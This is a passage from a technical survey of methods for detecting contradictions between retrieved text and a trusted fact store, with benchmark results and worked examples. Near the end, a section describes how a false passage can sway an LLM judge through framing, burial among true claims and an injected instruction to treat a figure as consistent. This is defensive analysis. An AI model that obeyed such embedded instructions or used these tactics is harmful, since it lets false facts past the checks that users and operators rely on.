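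Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared leading embedding models with a simple method that only counts tokens. The embeddings were far better on standard classification tasks but only slightly better on seven datasets that test implied meaning, such as a speaker's attitude. None of these datasets tests factual contradictions, but the result suggests that a search is more likely to match the fact about Ostrov's job to "DLMR's boss" than to "Ostrov handed Lund the keys to the corner office".

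A system can use embedding similarity to choose which trusted facts to compare with a statement, then have a model read both texts and decide whether they contradict each other. It should retrieve several facts for each statement, because the relevant one may not be the most similar. Even then, a strict similarity cutoff can exclude it.

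## Embeddings trained to find contradictions

Ordinary embedding models, including recent ones, place a false near-copy close to the true fact. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite documents so that each denied one claim from its original. They then searched for the topic with two current embedding models. When the rewrite changed less than 2% of the document, the models scored the original higher in 58% and 56% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. A word-matching search scored the original higher in 84% of cases. That search ignores meaning, so the higher scores must come from the words that the rewrite added or removed.

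Cosine similarity alone can't distinguish sentences that agree from sentences that conflict, for the geometric reason given earlier. Some researchers therefore train a second score for conflict and add it to the cosine. To keep the check fast, the second score should be computed from numbers calculated separately for each text. The operator can then process the trusted store once, and each comparison needs only arithmetic. *SparseCL* reports that comparing one text with 100 others took about 3 milliseconds using stored embeddings and 0.9 seconds using a small model that takes both texts as input.

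### SparseCL and concentrated differences

*Contradiction Retrieval via Contrastive Learning with Sparsity* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the final published version of this method, also called SparseCL. The method assumes that a contradiction changes one fact and leaves the rest unchanged, while a paraphrase changes many small things. A suitable embedding model could then represent a contradiction as a large difference in a few entries of the embedding, and a paraphrase as small differences in many entries.

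SparseCL keeps an ordinary embedding model *E* and adds a second, specially trained model *E*ₛ. For a retrieved statement *r* and a stored fact *f*, the score is:

$$F(r,f)=\cos\bigl(E(r),E(f)\bigr)+\alpha\,H\bigl(E_s(r)-E_s(f)\bigr)$$

The cosine finds texts on the same matter, and *H* measures how concentrated the difference between the two special embeddings is. The weight *α* sets the balance. *H* is the Hoyer sparsity, which for a difference *x* with *D* entries is:

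$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt{D}-\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{D}-1}$$

Here ‖*x*‖₁ is the sum of the entries without their signs and ‖*x*‖₂ is the ordinary length. *H* is 1 if only one entry differs from zero and 0 if all entries are equally large. With four entries, √*D* is 2, and three possible differences give:

| Difference | Sum of entries | Length | Hoyer sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
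| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The first and last differences have the same length, so they would get the same score on a distance measure, but their Hoyer sparsity values are at opposite ends of the scale.

The measure ignores the size of the difference, as *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) points out. A difference of (0.008, 0, 0, 0) also scores 1. For an exact copy of a stored fact, the difference is zero and the formula divides zero by zero, so the software needs a separate rule for copies.

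The researchers trained *E*ₛ on sets of three passages, each containing an original, a contradiction of it and a similar passage that agreed with it. Training made the difference between the embeddings of the original and the contradiction sparser than the difference between those of the original and the agreeing passage. On one test set, the median sparsity before training was about 0.21 for contradictions, paraphrases and unrelated pairs, roughly what 768 entries drawn at random from a bell curve would give. After training, it was 0.63 for contradictions, 0.28 for paraphrases and still 0.21 for unrelated pairs.

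The best weight *α* varied widely. With one embedding model, it was 0.18 on a collection of debates and 4.82 on a set of encyclopedia passages, so an operator would need labelled examples from their own field to set it.

### MOLDCAST and conflicting values

Banerjee and Usbeck posted MOLDCAST, a different second score, in December 2026. Their model describes each text by *n* slots. Each slot *c* has a commitment *a*, a number between 0 and 1 for how far the text fills the slot, and a value *v*, a short list of numbers for what it fills it with. Two texts clash if both fill a slot with different values:

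$$K(r,f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}a_c^{r}\,a_c^{f}\,\lVert v_c^{r}-v_c^{f}\rVert^2$$

If either text leaves a slot empty, one of the commitments is near 0 and the slot adds almost nothing. The full score is again the cosine plus *α* times this clash.

For example, a model might have two slots and represent each value as one number. One slot could stand for the plant and the other for its pressure limit, with both texts filling both slots completely. The numbers are codes the model has learned, not pressures.

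| | Slot 1 (plant) | Slot 2 (limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored fact, "The Delmar plant's pressure limit is 15 bar" | 3 | 1 |
| Statement (j), "The limit is 25 bar" | 3 | 5 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 16 |

The clash is (0 + 16)/2 = 8, and all of it comes from the limit.

Multiplying out the square separates the statement's numbers from the stored fact's. For one slot:

$$a^r a^f\lVert v^r-v^f\rVert^2=a^r\bigl(a^f\lVert v^f\rVert^2\bigr)+\bigl(a^r\lVert v^r\rVert^2\bigr)a^f-2\,(a^r v^r)\cdot(a^f v^f)$$

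In each term, one factor depends only on the statement and the other only on the stored fact. The software can therefore save the list (*a*‖*v*‖², *a*, *av*) for each slot of a stored fact and build (*a*, *a*‖*v*‖², −2*av*) for each slot of the statement. To get the clash, it multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by *n*. In the example, slot 1 gives (9, 1, 3) and (1, 9, −6), whose products add up to 9 + 9 − 18 = 0. Slot 2 gives (1, 1, 1) and (1, 25, −10), whose products add up to 16.

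This kind of sum is an inner product, which standard search indexes compute, so MOLDCAST can score an entire store in one search. SparseCL's sparsity is not an inner product, so SparseCL first fetches the 1,000 most similar texts by cosine and then reorders them. MOLDCAST's main version also stores fewer numbers per text, 928 compared with 1,536 for SparseCL. Both differences matter more for millions of passages than for a small trusted store.

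A statement never clashes with itself, because every difference in the formula is zero. This works only because the software builds two different lists for each text, one as a statement and one as a stored fact. If the two lists were the same, their inner product would be a sum of squares, which is positive unless every entry is zero.

The trained models don't use the slots quite as the design intends. Every slot has a high commitment for every text, so no text counts as "silent" on a fact. A high clash therefore can't distinguish a text that contradicts a fact from one that is unrelated to it. For example, a statement about the canteen's opening hours could clash strongly with the fact about Ostrov. Ranking by clash alone puts unrelated passages first, and only the cosine keeps them out of the results.

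### Level results on the older benchmarks

Banerjee and Usbeck first compared the two methods on SparseCL's own benchmarks. For two of these, named MSMARCO and HotpotQA after their source collections, GPT-4 wrote three paraphrases and three contradictions of each passage. Each search uses one paraphrase as the query and should rank the contradictions above the other paraphrases. The measure, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the contradictions move up the first ten results.

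| Score used | MSMARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 0.600 | 0.597 |
| SparseCL | 0.909 | 0.966 |
| SparseCL, query removed | 0.686 | 0.827 |
| MOLDCAST | 0.927 | 0.957 |
| MOLDCAST, query removed | 0.859 | 0.940 |

Averaged over these two benchmarks and a third made of debate arguments, the methods are level, at 0.857 for MOLDCAST and 0.860 for SparseCL.

The rows marked "query removed" are a control in which Banerjee and Usbeck replaced each query's trained representation with the average over all queries. The trained part could then respond only to the passage, and only the cosine compared the passage with the query. MOLDCAST still kept 79% of its gain over cosine on MSMARCO and 95% on HotpotQA, while SparseCL kept 28% and 63%.

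GPT-4's contradictions evidently have a recognisable style. Some use placeholder names such as "John Doe" or play down their subject with phrases such as "remained obscure". One contradiction in SparseCL's data describes ice hockey as a non-contact sport in which players kick a leather ball on grass. On HotpotQA, a single MOLDCAST slot could pick a contradiction over a paraphrase 99% of the time without any query. An ordinary error, such as a wrong pressure limit in a maintenance report, would not have this style.

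The same weakness affects the experiment in *SparseCL* that comes closest to a trusted-store check. The researchers added contradictory passages written by GPT-4 to a document collection and treated one correct version of each passage as known to be true. For each trusted passage, they deleted the three documents with the highest contradiction scores. The measured share of planted passages in search results fell from 44% to 2% on HotpotQA and from 41% to 4% on MSMARCO.

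The test corpus contained exactly three planted contradictions per passage, so the method never had to decide whether a contradiction existed. In a real collection, deleting three documents for every trusted fact would remove many harmless ones. An operator would need a cut-off score instead, and neither SparseCL nor MOLDCAST comes with recall and precision measured at one.

### Real edits from Wikipedia

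For a fairer test, Banerjee and Usbeck used VitaminC, a dataset of Wikipedia revisions that Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay introduced in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021). They took pairs of sentences from before and after a factual edit, and used the machine-translated paraphrases described earlier as queries. The paraphrase of each sentence should retrieve the other sentence in the pair, so every sentence is the right answer to one query and the wrong answer to the other. A score that depends only on a passage's style can get at most one of the two queries right.

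The test had 3,932 queries. The table gives the share for which the contradiction ranked above the agreeing sentence:

| Score used | Contradiction ranked higher | With the query removed |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 1.2% | not applicable |
| SparseCL | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| MOLDCAST | 39.9% | 12.5% |

MOLDCAST does much better than SparseCL, and most of its gain now depends on the query. But it still scores the contradicting sentence above the agreeing one in only two cases out of five, which is worse than choosing at random. The cosine part of the score strongly favours the agreeing sentence and usually outweighs the contradiction part.

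SparseCL's trained measure did not separate contradictions from agreeing sentences on this data. Its median sparsity was 0.209 for contradictions and 0.210 for agreement, the same as for random differences. Banerjee and Usbeck suggest that a paraphrased query already differs from both sentences in many words, so one changed fact hardly affects how concentrated the difference is. They trained SparseCL themselves, but the same procedure reproduced its published result on HotpotQA, so a training mistake is unlikely. They used the default settings, and other settings might work better.

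The benchmark also suits MOLDCAST, because 61% of its queries involve a changed number, 21% a changed name and only 1% an added or removed negation. Only the benchmark's makers have tested MOLDCAST on it so far.

For a trusted store, the ranking matters only if agreeing texts can push conflicting ones down the results. If the store has a single entry for Delmar's pressure limit, plain cosine will find it whether the retrieved statement agrees with it or not. The problem can arise when an operator starts from a trusted fact and searches a large collection for documents that contradict it. In the debate benchmark, *SparseCL* reports that a cosine search scored 0.471 with one version of the query argument in the collection and 0.228 with three, because the agreeing versions took the top places. With the sparsity score added, the result stayed at about 0.62.

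### Numbers recognised by their form

Banerjee and Usbeck found that MOLDCAST's values act as fingerprints of the numbers in a sentence. The 16 slots are near-copies of one another, so no slot stands for a plant or a limit, unlike in the example above.

To test this, they wrote five sentence templates, such as one about a town's residents and one about a team's wins, and filled each with the numbers from 1 to 100 in digits and in words. They then compared the clashes:

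- The same number in two different templates clashed about 5% as much as two different numbers did.
- A number in words and the same number in digits clashed about half as much as different numbers.
- Numbers with the same last digit, such as 6 and 16, clashed about a quarter less than other pairs.
- The size of the gap made no difference, so 6 and 7 clashed as much as 6 and 90.

The first result is useful because the model can detect a changed number even in a reworded sentence, which ordinary embeddings do poorly. The last result means that the model does not distinguish small numerical differences from large ones. Banerjee and Usbeck conclude that it rates "about 1,200" and "1,250" as just as contradictory as 1,200 and 9,000. The probe stopped at 100, so this example extrapolates to larger numbers.

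Rounding and unit conversion will therefore cause false alarms, because the model is likely to treat 1,500 kPa, 218 psi and 15 bar as different limits. Deng and colleagues found a related problem in ordinary embedding models, which treat 8% and 0.08 differently. Converting every figure to the stored unit before embedding would help with unit differences, but rounded figures would still need to be compared by value, which a record check already does.

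Aliases are likely to cause errors too. Because the benchmark's paraphrases keep every number and capitalised word, the agreeing sentences in training never used another name for the same company or another figure for the same quantity. A model trained on them could easily learn to treat any new name or number as a sign of conflict, and "DLMR" would then make a true statement look more contradictory. An operator could add agreeing examples with aliases and converted units to the training data, but neither team has tested this.

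The results for the Delmar statements are again estimates, this time for a MOLDCAST model trained on the Wikipedia edits, with full names filled in first:

| Statements | Difference from the stored fact | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| (j) | Another number | Flagged |
| (b) | Another name | Probably flagged |
| (c), (g) | Another name, in different words | Uncertain |
| (d) | An added "not" | Uncertain |
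| (a) | Different words and no year | Uncertain |
| (i) | The same limit in another unit | Flagged (error) |
| (e), (f), (h) | Another name, but no conflict | Probably flagged (error) |

On these estimates, the score flags two contradictions and four harmless statements. The result for statement (d) is uncertain because the training data contained few negations. Statement (a), "Delmar Foods is run by Maria Ostrov", might clash because the stored fact contains the number 2021 and the statement doesn't. Storing the name and the starting year as separate facts would avoid that.

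### Instructions, invented contradictions and negation words

A trained model can also rely on cosine similarity alone if the query includes an instruction. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, put a phrase such as "Find arguments supporting" before each claim. The instruction changes the query's embedding but not those of the stored texts, so a claim no longer has to lie closest to its own paraphrases.

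Without training, the instruction had little effect on the models' results. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the largest of the three models tested, 33.5% of the retrieved arguments were on the wrong side. Training on pairs of opposing arguments about the same claim cut this to 3.9%, but 11.7% of the results were now about a different claim. The researchers call this problem "topical collapse". It happens because the model gives more weight to words such as "refutes" and less to the subject.

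Adding off-topic arguments and artificially reversed arguments to the training data lowered the off-topic share to 7.8%. The two smaller models could not do both tasks, and with the mixed data they again retrieved more arguments from the wrong side. Arguing against a claim is also a looser relation than contradicting a fact, so these rates may not apply to a trusted store.

*CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looks for conflicting rules in workplace policies without any special training. For each rule, a language model invents a contradictory one, for example by turning a ban on leave in an employee's last two weeks into a permission. The software then ranks the other rules by their average similarity to the real rule and the invented one. In a local government's policies, this raised the share of planted conflicts found in the top 20 results from 81% with plain similarity to 88%. In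 a university's policies, plain similarity already found 98%.

An operator could have a model write such contradictions in advance for every trusted fact. For (d), this would supply the sentence "Maria Ostrov is not chief executive of Delmar Foods", which a plain store lacks. For (j), though, the model would have to guess which wrong number a document might contain.

Another approach is to search widely and keep only sentences with negating phrases such as "no evidence of". *Negation is Not Semantic* tested this on biomedical claims, with a small model classifying the remaining sentences. The score, which was the average of one divided by the rank of the first correct result, was 0.766 when embeddings supplied the candidates and 0.750 when a word search did, so the two searches performed about equally well with this filter. However, the filter would discard (b) and (j), which contradict the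 store without any negation. In a later public evaluation on the much larger PubMed collection, human assessors confirmed only 5% of the contradictions that the word-search version returned. The best of the eight systems they assessed reached 8%.

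## Embedding search followed by a model that reads both statements

An embedding check compresses each text into numbers before comparing the two. A model that reads both texts together can also consider what "boss" refers to or whether two dates overlap, but running it on every stored fact is too slow. At 20 milliseconds per pair, comparing one statement with 10,000 facts would take more than three minutes.

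Systems therefore work in two stages. A candidate search finds the few stored facts that might be relevant to the statement. Then a pairwise judge, either an NLI classifier or a language model, compares the statement with each of them. If any candidate contradicts the statement, the verdict is "contradicted". Otherwise, it is "supported" if any candidate supports the statement and "silent" if none does.

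The check finds a contradiction only if both stages work:

$$R=R_{\text{search}}\times R_{\text{judge}}$$

Here *R*<sub>search</sub> is the share of contradictions for which the search returns the conflicting fact, and *R*<sub>judge</sub> is the share of those that the judge detects. If these are 90% and 80%, the whole check finds 72% of contradictions. A better judge can't make up for a failed search, because it is never given the conflicting fact.

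### Searching by words and embeddings

Hybrid search ranks candidates by shared words as well as by embedding similarity. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AtomMem*, use it in a memory for conversational agents. Their system first discards facts about other people or periods, then scores the rest against the new text:

$$S=0.7\,\cos(a,b)+0.3\,J(K_a,K_b)$$

The first part compares the embeddings *a* and *b*, and the second is the Jaccard similarity of the two keyword lists.

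Suppose statement (j), "The limit is 25 bar", has the keywords "Delmar plant", "pressure limit" and "25 bar" once the context is filled in. It and the stored limit have four distinct keywords between them and share two, so *J* is 0.5. If the cosine is 0.95, the score is 0.665 + 0.15, or about 0.82. Statement (c), "DLMR's boss is Peter Lund", shares no keywords with the fact about Ostrov, so if the cosine is 0.60, the score is 0.42. An unrelated fact containing "DLMR" could rank higher. Replacing aliases before the search and fetching several candidates reduce this risk.

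A language model then reads the new text with the top-ranked facts and changes a stored fact only if the new text contradicts it. Yao and colleagues compared this with a broader rule that rewrites a fact whenever new information concerns the same item. The broader rule made 959 changes and the conflict rule made 301, and the memory answered every type of question better with the conflict rule. The experiment shows that treating additions as conflicts makes a memory's answers worse, but it did not measure the share of contradictions found.

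Combining keyword search with embedding search may add little. In Sami and colleagues' test on a local government's policies, keyword search put 78% of the planted conflicts in the top 20 results, compared with 81% for embedding search and 82% for the combination. In the university's policies, keyword search and embedding search each found 98%, and the combination found 100%.

Adding context made a bigger difference in the university's policies. A language model wrote one sentence for each rule saying what the rule covered and who it applied to, and the software embedded that sentence with the rule. This raised the embedding search from 74% to 98%, but by only one point in the local government's policies. Retrieved statements such as "The limit is 25 bar" also need this kind of context.

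### Where to set the cutoff

A system can fetch a fixed number of candidates or only those above a similarity cutoff. *MELD* (Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harm a strict cutoff can do. MELD lets several agents combine their memories. It decides whether to merge each incoming claim with a stored one, link the two or record a conflict.

In a test on 104 pairs of claims, including 26 contradictions, MELD reported 23% of the contradictions when it acted only on those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Lowering the cutoff to 0.12 raised this to 96%. A high cutoff can miss claims that conflict but share few words, such as the claim that the Sun is mostly hydrogen and helium and the claim that most of its mass is carbon.

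MELD normally tests only the best candidate, so it can miss a contradiction with the second best. *AMA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible method for an agent's memory. A judge first assesses whether the retrieved memories are relevant and, if too few are, triggers another search, up to a fixed number of rounds. It then looks for conflicts. A trusted-store check could use the same loop before returning "silent", though each extra round adds delay. When AMA finds a conflict, it updates or deletes the old memory, which a trusted-store check should not do.

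### NLI classifiers as judges

An NLI classifier takes both texts as a single input and returns probabilities for entailment ("supported"), contradiction ("contradicted") and neutral ("silent").

In MELD, the classifier prevents most wrong merges. Of the 104 test pairs, 78 should not have been merged. The software wrongly merged seven of these with an embedding threshold alone, and one with the classifier added. Changing the embedding model did not raise the number of wrong merges, but changing the classifier raised it to two or three. Lovén and colleagues conclude that the inference step, not the embedding, guards against merging contradictions. The numbers are small, and the researchers constructed the pairs themselves.

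Another test used 48 pairs from a question-answering dataset, eight of which contained an altered value. The classifier caught all eight but also flagged 13 neutral pairs, in which neither text confirms or denies the other, so its precision was 38%.

*Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme form of this problem. The classifier used, bart-large-mnli, gave a contradiction probability of about 0.99 both to real contradictions and to unrelated texts. Such a classifier could report a contradiction between "Delmar Foods is run by Maria Ostrov" and the stored pressure limit. The researchers therefore ignored its contradiction score when comparing documents with answers and relied on entailment.

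One contradicted candidate is enough to flag a statement, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of candidates. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless pairs and the errors are independent, a harmless statement with five candidates has a 23% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.95⁵). A classifier should therefore receive only candidates about the same entity and attribute as the statement.

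*Trustworthy RAG* also shows what happens without a trusted store. Its detector looks for suspicious wording, odd formatting, disagreement within or between documents, and passages whose embeddings stand apart from the rest. Giri and colleagues altered documents in four ways and ran a separate test for each, with about 15 altered samples per run:

| Alteration | Share detected |
|---|---|
| An added instruction to the model | 100% |
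| An added contradictory sentence | 53% |
| Misleading qualifiers | 20% |
| A name or number swapped in place | 0% |

With so few samples, the true rate for swaps could be as high as 20%. The researchers also counted it as a miss when the system never retrieved the altered document. Even so, the result fits the design, because a swapped name, like the wrong playlist count described earlier, doesn't make the wording unusual.

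Classifiers do worse than language models on policy text. Sami and colleagues tested a classifier and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on pairs of rules without surrounding text. The classifier's F1 was 0.61 on the local government's policies and 0.47 on the university's, compared with 0.77 and 0.71 for GPT-5.1. The classifier missed nearly all conflicts over deadlines or who has the authority to approve something. It should do better on short, self-contained facts than on rules with exceptions.

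### A language model as judge

Zahweh and colleagues tested the two-stage design most fully. Their system checks each new document passage against a collection before adding it. It fetches the 30 nearest passages by embedding, keeps those from other files with a cosine similarity above 0.55, and gives each one, paired with the new passage, to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The prompt contains eight worked examples and an instruction to find claims about the same entity, measure and period before looking for disagreement. The model returns a verdict, a confidence and a reason. If the verdict is a conflict, the system withholds the new passage until a person decides which version to keep.

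| Test material | Pairs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER: claims and Wikipedia evidence | 1,050 | 79.4% | 83.1% | 81.2% |
| SICK: short everyday sentences | 1,050 | 95.5% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| New passages containing six claims | 600 | 81.9% | 84.3% | 83.1% |
| Passages from PDF documents | 617 | 95.1% | 78.7% | 86.1% |
| WikiContradict: real contradictions | 190 | not applicable | 67.4% | not applicable |

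All the rows describe the judge alone and exclude losses from the search. Like the classifiers, the judge has trouble with "silent" cases. On FEVER, it flagged 30.7% of the claims that the evidence neither confirmed nor refuted, compared with 11.3% of the claims that the evidence supported.

On WikiContradict, only 84.2% of the 190 conflicting pairs exceeded the similarity cutoff. The system would never have passed the other 30 to the judge, which could recognise half of them. Together, the filter and judge would catch 113 of the 190 pairs (59.5%). The judge found 75.2% of the explicit contradictions but only 53.6% of those that required reasoning.

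In the PDF test, by contrast, the judge missed more conflicts than the filter did. The researchers wrote 100 documents of five passages each, then made a revised version of each in which two passages gave a different answer to a question. Since the two versions had nearly the same wording, the filter lost only one of 211 conflicting passages. The judge missed 21% of the conflicting pairs that reached it. Most of the pairs it missed were identical except for one name or number, and its explanations mentioned the difference but called it immaterial.

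The judge can therefore miss a minimal edit, and the search can fail to find the corresponding trusted statement when a fact is heavily paraphrased. For near-identical texts, software can list the words that differ and send any changed name or number to a record check. This should catch many of the edits the judge misses, since exact comparison found every one-dollar change in Patil's test. Developers can also specify in the judge's prompt that the size of a difference doesn't affect whether two values conflict.

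Zahweh and colleagues then asked 500 questions, 200 of them about altered passages. For those 200, the five passages given to the answering model included altered text 85% of the time without the check and 18% with it. A simulated user resolved every detected conflict in favour of the original, which is similar to treating the originals as a trusted store.

The effect on the answers was smaller. Even without the check, only 3.5% of answers contained the false value, and the check reduced this to 0.5%. Accuracy on the affected questions rose from 61.0% to 63.5%, though this could be due to chance. Accuracy on a clean collection was 66.5%. More believable errors might do greater harm, because a substitute such as a random other person's name is often implausible.

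On FEVER and SICK, the model gave every conflict it reported a confidence of at least 0.85, so the system's threshold of 0.40 never changed a verdict. Prompting this model for a confidence score therefore gives the operator no useful way to trade recall for precision.

The second concerns another judge, which ran after retrieval. Its prompt counted two claims as contradictory only if they gave incompatible values for the same attribute of the same entity in the same period. When the new passage grew from one claim to six, this judge's recall fell from 86.3% to 52.0%, because the answer format made it choose a single pair of claims. Splitting passages into separate statements before the check avoids this.

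### Results with newer models

CLASH, a system by Sami and colleagues, uses a more recent judge. GPT-5 mini first screens candidate pairs in batches and keeps any that might conflict. For the local government's policies, it cut about 31,000 pairs to 490 while keeping 92 of the 100 planted conflicts. GPT-5.1 then reads each remaining pair, either alone or with the five clauses on either side of each rule.

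| Policies | Text given to GPT-5.1 | Planted conflicts found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local government | The two rules only | 81 of 100 | 29 |
| Local government | Rules with surrounding clauses | 76 of 100 | 5 |
| University | The two rules only | 43 of 50 | 29 |
| University | Rules with surrounding clauses | 43 of 50 | 6 |

The extra text removes most false alarms because policies often state a rule in one clause and its exception in the next. The counts somewhat understate false alarms because the researchers excluded detections that paired a planted rule with the wrong real one.

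GPT-5.1 still rejects some real conflicts. When given the surrounding clauses, it caused 16 of the 24 misses in the local government's policies and all seven in the university's. In most of these, it treated the two rules as governing different situations. The error resembles gpt-4o-mini's tendency to dismiss differences as immaterial, but GPT-5.1 gives a reason why both texts can stand.

The language models that read the surrounding clauses found a smaller share of conflicts between documents than within one document, a difference the overall figures don't show. This matters for a trusted store because a retrieved statement and a trusted fact usually come from different documents. In the local government's policies, the models found 82% to 94% of conflicts within one document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents, for which the researchers had rewritten the conflicting rule in the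 other document's vocabulary. The gap was smaller in the university's policies, where the models found 85% to 89% of conflicts within one document and 74% to 83% of those between documents.

Giving the judge tools to search for more evidence lowered the best F1 from 0.84 to 0.69 in one set of policies and from 0.87 to 0.73 in the other. Sami and colleagues suggest that the broader search returned unrelated material, which the model then used to explain conflicts away.

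*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* tested how well models from 2026 identify conflicts among search results. The researchers took 96 search queries whose results agreed and altered one result per query to give a plausible wrong answer. Models then read all the results for a query, about nine on average, and chose one of five descriptions of how the sources related. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose "misinformation" for 52.1% of the altered sets and 3.1% of the originals. This task is harder than a pairwise judge's because no source was marked as trusted. Still, the result suggests that a newer model won't reliably report one false value among several correct ones unless the check directs it to the relevant pair.

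The same experiment included 11 decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. Their top answer was "misinformation" for 7.3% to 66.7% of the altered sets, depending on the model. Their probabilities were more informative than their top answers. For 10 of the 11, a randomly chosen altered set had a higher misinformation probability than a randomly chosen original at least 75% of the time. An operator with labelled examples could therefore set a useful threshold, which was not possible with gpt-4o-mini's stated confidence.

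### The ten test statements

The table gives estimated results for the ten Delmar statements, assuming the search has returned the right fact. Both judges receive the full names from the context. The language model's prompt also includes a list of aliases, the rule that Delmar has one chief executive at a time, and a statement that both stored facts are current.

| Retrieved statement | Right verdict | NLI classifier | Language model |
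|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Delmar Foods is run by Maria Ostrov | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| (b) Peter Lund is chief executive of Delmar Foods | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| (c) DLMR's boss is Peter Lund | Contradicted | Uncertain | Contradicted |
| (d) Maria Ostrov is not chief executive of Delmar Foods | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| (e) Lund was chief executive in 2019 | Silent | Uncertain | Silent |
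| (f) Lund is Delmar's finance chief | Silent | Uncertain | Silent |
| (g) Since Ostrov left, Lund has led the firm | Contradicted | Contradicted | Probably contradicted |
| (h) The report that Lund is chief executive is false | Supported | Uncertain | Supported |
| (i) The limit is 1,500 kPa | Supported | Contradicted (error) | Supported |
| (j) The limit is 25 bar | Contradicted | Contradicted | Probably contradicted |

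The language model could get all ten right. Its most likely errors are accepting (g) as a legitimate update and dismissing the changed number in (j). In a large store, (c) might also fail before reaching the model if the search doesn't connect "DLMR's boss" with Ostrov's job.

This is an easy test, though, because the ten sentences are short and contain all the necessary context. Measured recall on real contradictions is much lower. Most of the classifier's uncertain results involve knowledge that neither sentence contains, such as what DLMR stands for. An operator could add that knowledge to the stored text, but small classifiers learn mainly from plain sentence pairs and may not use the addition well.

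### Time and cost per pair

Published timings are only a rough guide because they come from different machines and tasks. Lovén and colleagues timed a small classifier. *Mnemon* (2026), a paper on a memory system, compares a decision model with ordinary language models on judging 24 records in one call.

| Judge | Work measured | Total time | Time per pair or record |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier on an ordinary processor | 1 pair | 19.4 ms | 19.4 ms |
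| NLI classifier on a graphics processor | 1 pair | 8.0 ms | 8.0 ms |
| Decision model | 24 records | 0.34 s | 14 ms |
| Language models in *Mnemon* | 24 records | 1.05–3.74 s | 44–156 ms |
| GPT-5.1 in CLASH, ten calls at once | 490 pairs | 73 s | 149 ms |

In that time, the decision model answered two questions about each record, while the language models answered only one. Embedding the new claim took MELD another 4 ms on an ordinary processor, and scanning the stored claims took 3.8 ms per 1,000. The judge therefore takes most of the time unless the store is large.

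Suppose a query returns five passages with 16 factual statements in total, and the search finds five candidates for each statement. At the rates in the table, the classifier would take about 1.6 seconds to check the resulting 80 pairs on an ordinary processor, or 0.6 seconds on a graphics processor. GPT-5.1 would need about 12 seconds, which is too long for most chat systems.

A similarity cutoff reduces the number of pairs the judge must read. In Zahweh and colleagues' PDF test, the search could return up to 30 pairs per passage, but only 0.72 on average reached the judge. The cutoff can also remove conflicting pairs, and on WikiContradict the same cutoff removed almost one in six.

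Another option is to run a cheaper model first and send only its least confident answers to a more expensive one. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, the paid decision models cost $0.04 to $0.41 per 1,000 queries, compared with $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its lowest reasoning setting. They answered in 0.26 to 0.72 seconds, compared with 2.18 for Gemini. When the researchers sent the least confident quarter of queries to Gemini, 8 of the 11 combinations were statistically level with Gemini alone, at 25% to 37% of its cost. The task was to classify why sources disagreed, so an operator would have to repeat the comparison on contradictions with trusted facts.

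The judge can also read all five candidates for a statement in one call, which would cut the 80 calls to 16 and could catch contradictions that involve more than two texts. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) gives an example with three memos. The first names Ms. Lee as the teacher of Algebra 101, the second gives her a slot at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the third places the course's teacher at 2 p.m. on Friday. The three memos conflict only when read together. A judge that reads one pair at a time will miss this, and a judge that reads several facts can find it only if the search has returned all the facts it needs.

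### How a passage can persuade the judge

The wording of a statement can influence the verdict of a model that reads the whole text, whereas a record check uses only the fields it extracts. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) tested this by rewriting claims with persuasion techniques. The rewrites lowered the accuracy of a trained classifier and of language-model verifiers, and did so substantially more than rewrites in an informal style. The models that wrote them had only about 7 billion parameters, so a stronger model might write more effective ones.

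A false passage can include a plausible reason for the judge to find no conflict with the trusted store. For example, "Following the May inspection, the limit is 25 bar" suggests that the stored fact is out of date, and "On the new line, the limit is 25 bar" suggests that the stored fact is about a different line. Either explanation could be true, and a good judge has to consider such differences, so these explanations are hard to dismiss. GPT-5.1 tends to decide that conflicting rules apply to different situations, even when nobody wrote them to mislead it.

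A passage can also surround one false claim with several true ones, which would exploit the weakness of the second judge in Zahweh and colleagues' system. Or it can include an instruction such as "treat this figure as consistent with earlier records", which is prompt injection in the security sense.

Giving the judge a single extracted statement removes most of the persuasive text, but also the context that prevents false alarms. A compromise is to give it the trusted fact's full context but only specific fields from the retrieved passage, such as its entity, date and scope. The judge can then return the two values and its reason for accepting or rejecting a conflict, and fixed rules can make the final decision. If the values differ and the only reason for accepting both is that the passage describes an update, the rules should still return "contradicted", because the system treats the stored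 fact as current.

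## False alarms, gaps and errors in the trusted store

Test sets contain far more contradictions than ordinary text does, so their precision figures overstate how often a flag will be right in practice. Suppose a system checks 10,000 retrieved statements, of which 1% contradict the store. Zahweh and colleagues' judge had a recall of 83.1% on claims paired with Wikipedia evidence, and it wrongly flagged 11.3% of supported claims. At those rates, it would flag about 83 of the 100 contradictions and about 1,119 of the other 9,900 statements. Of the 1,202 flags, 83 would be right, a precision of 7%.

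In general, if a share *π* of the statements contradict the store, *R* is the recall and *F* is the false positive rate, then:

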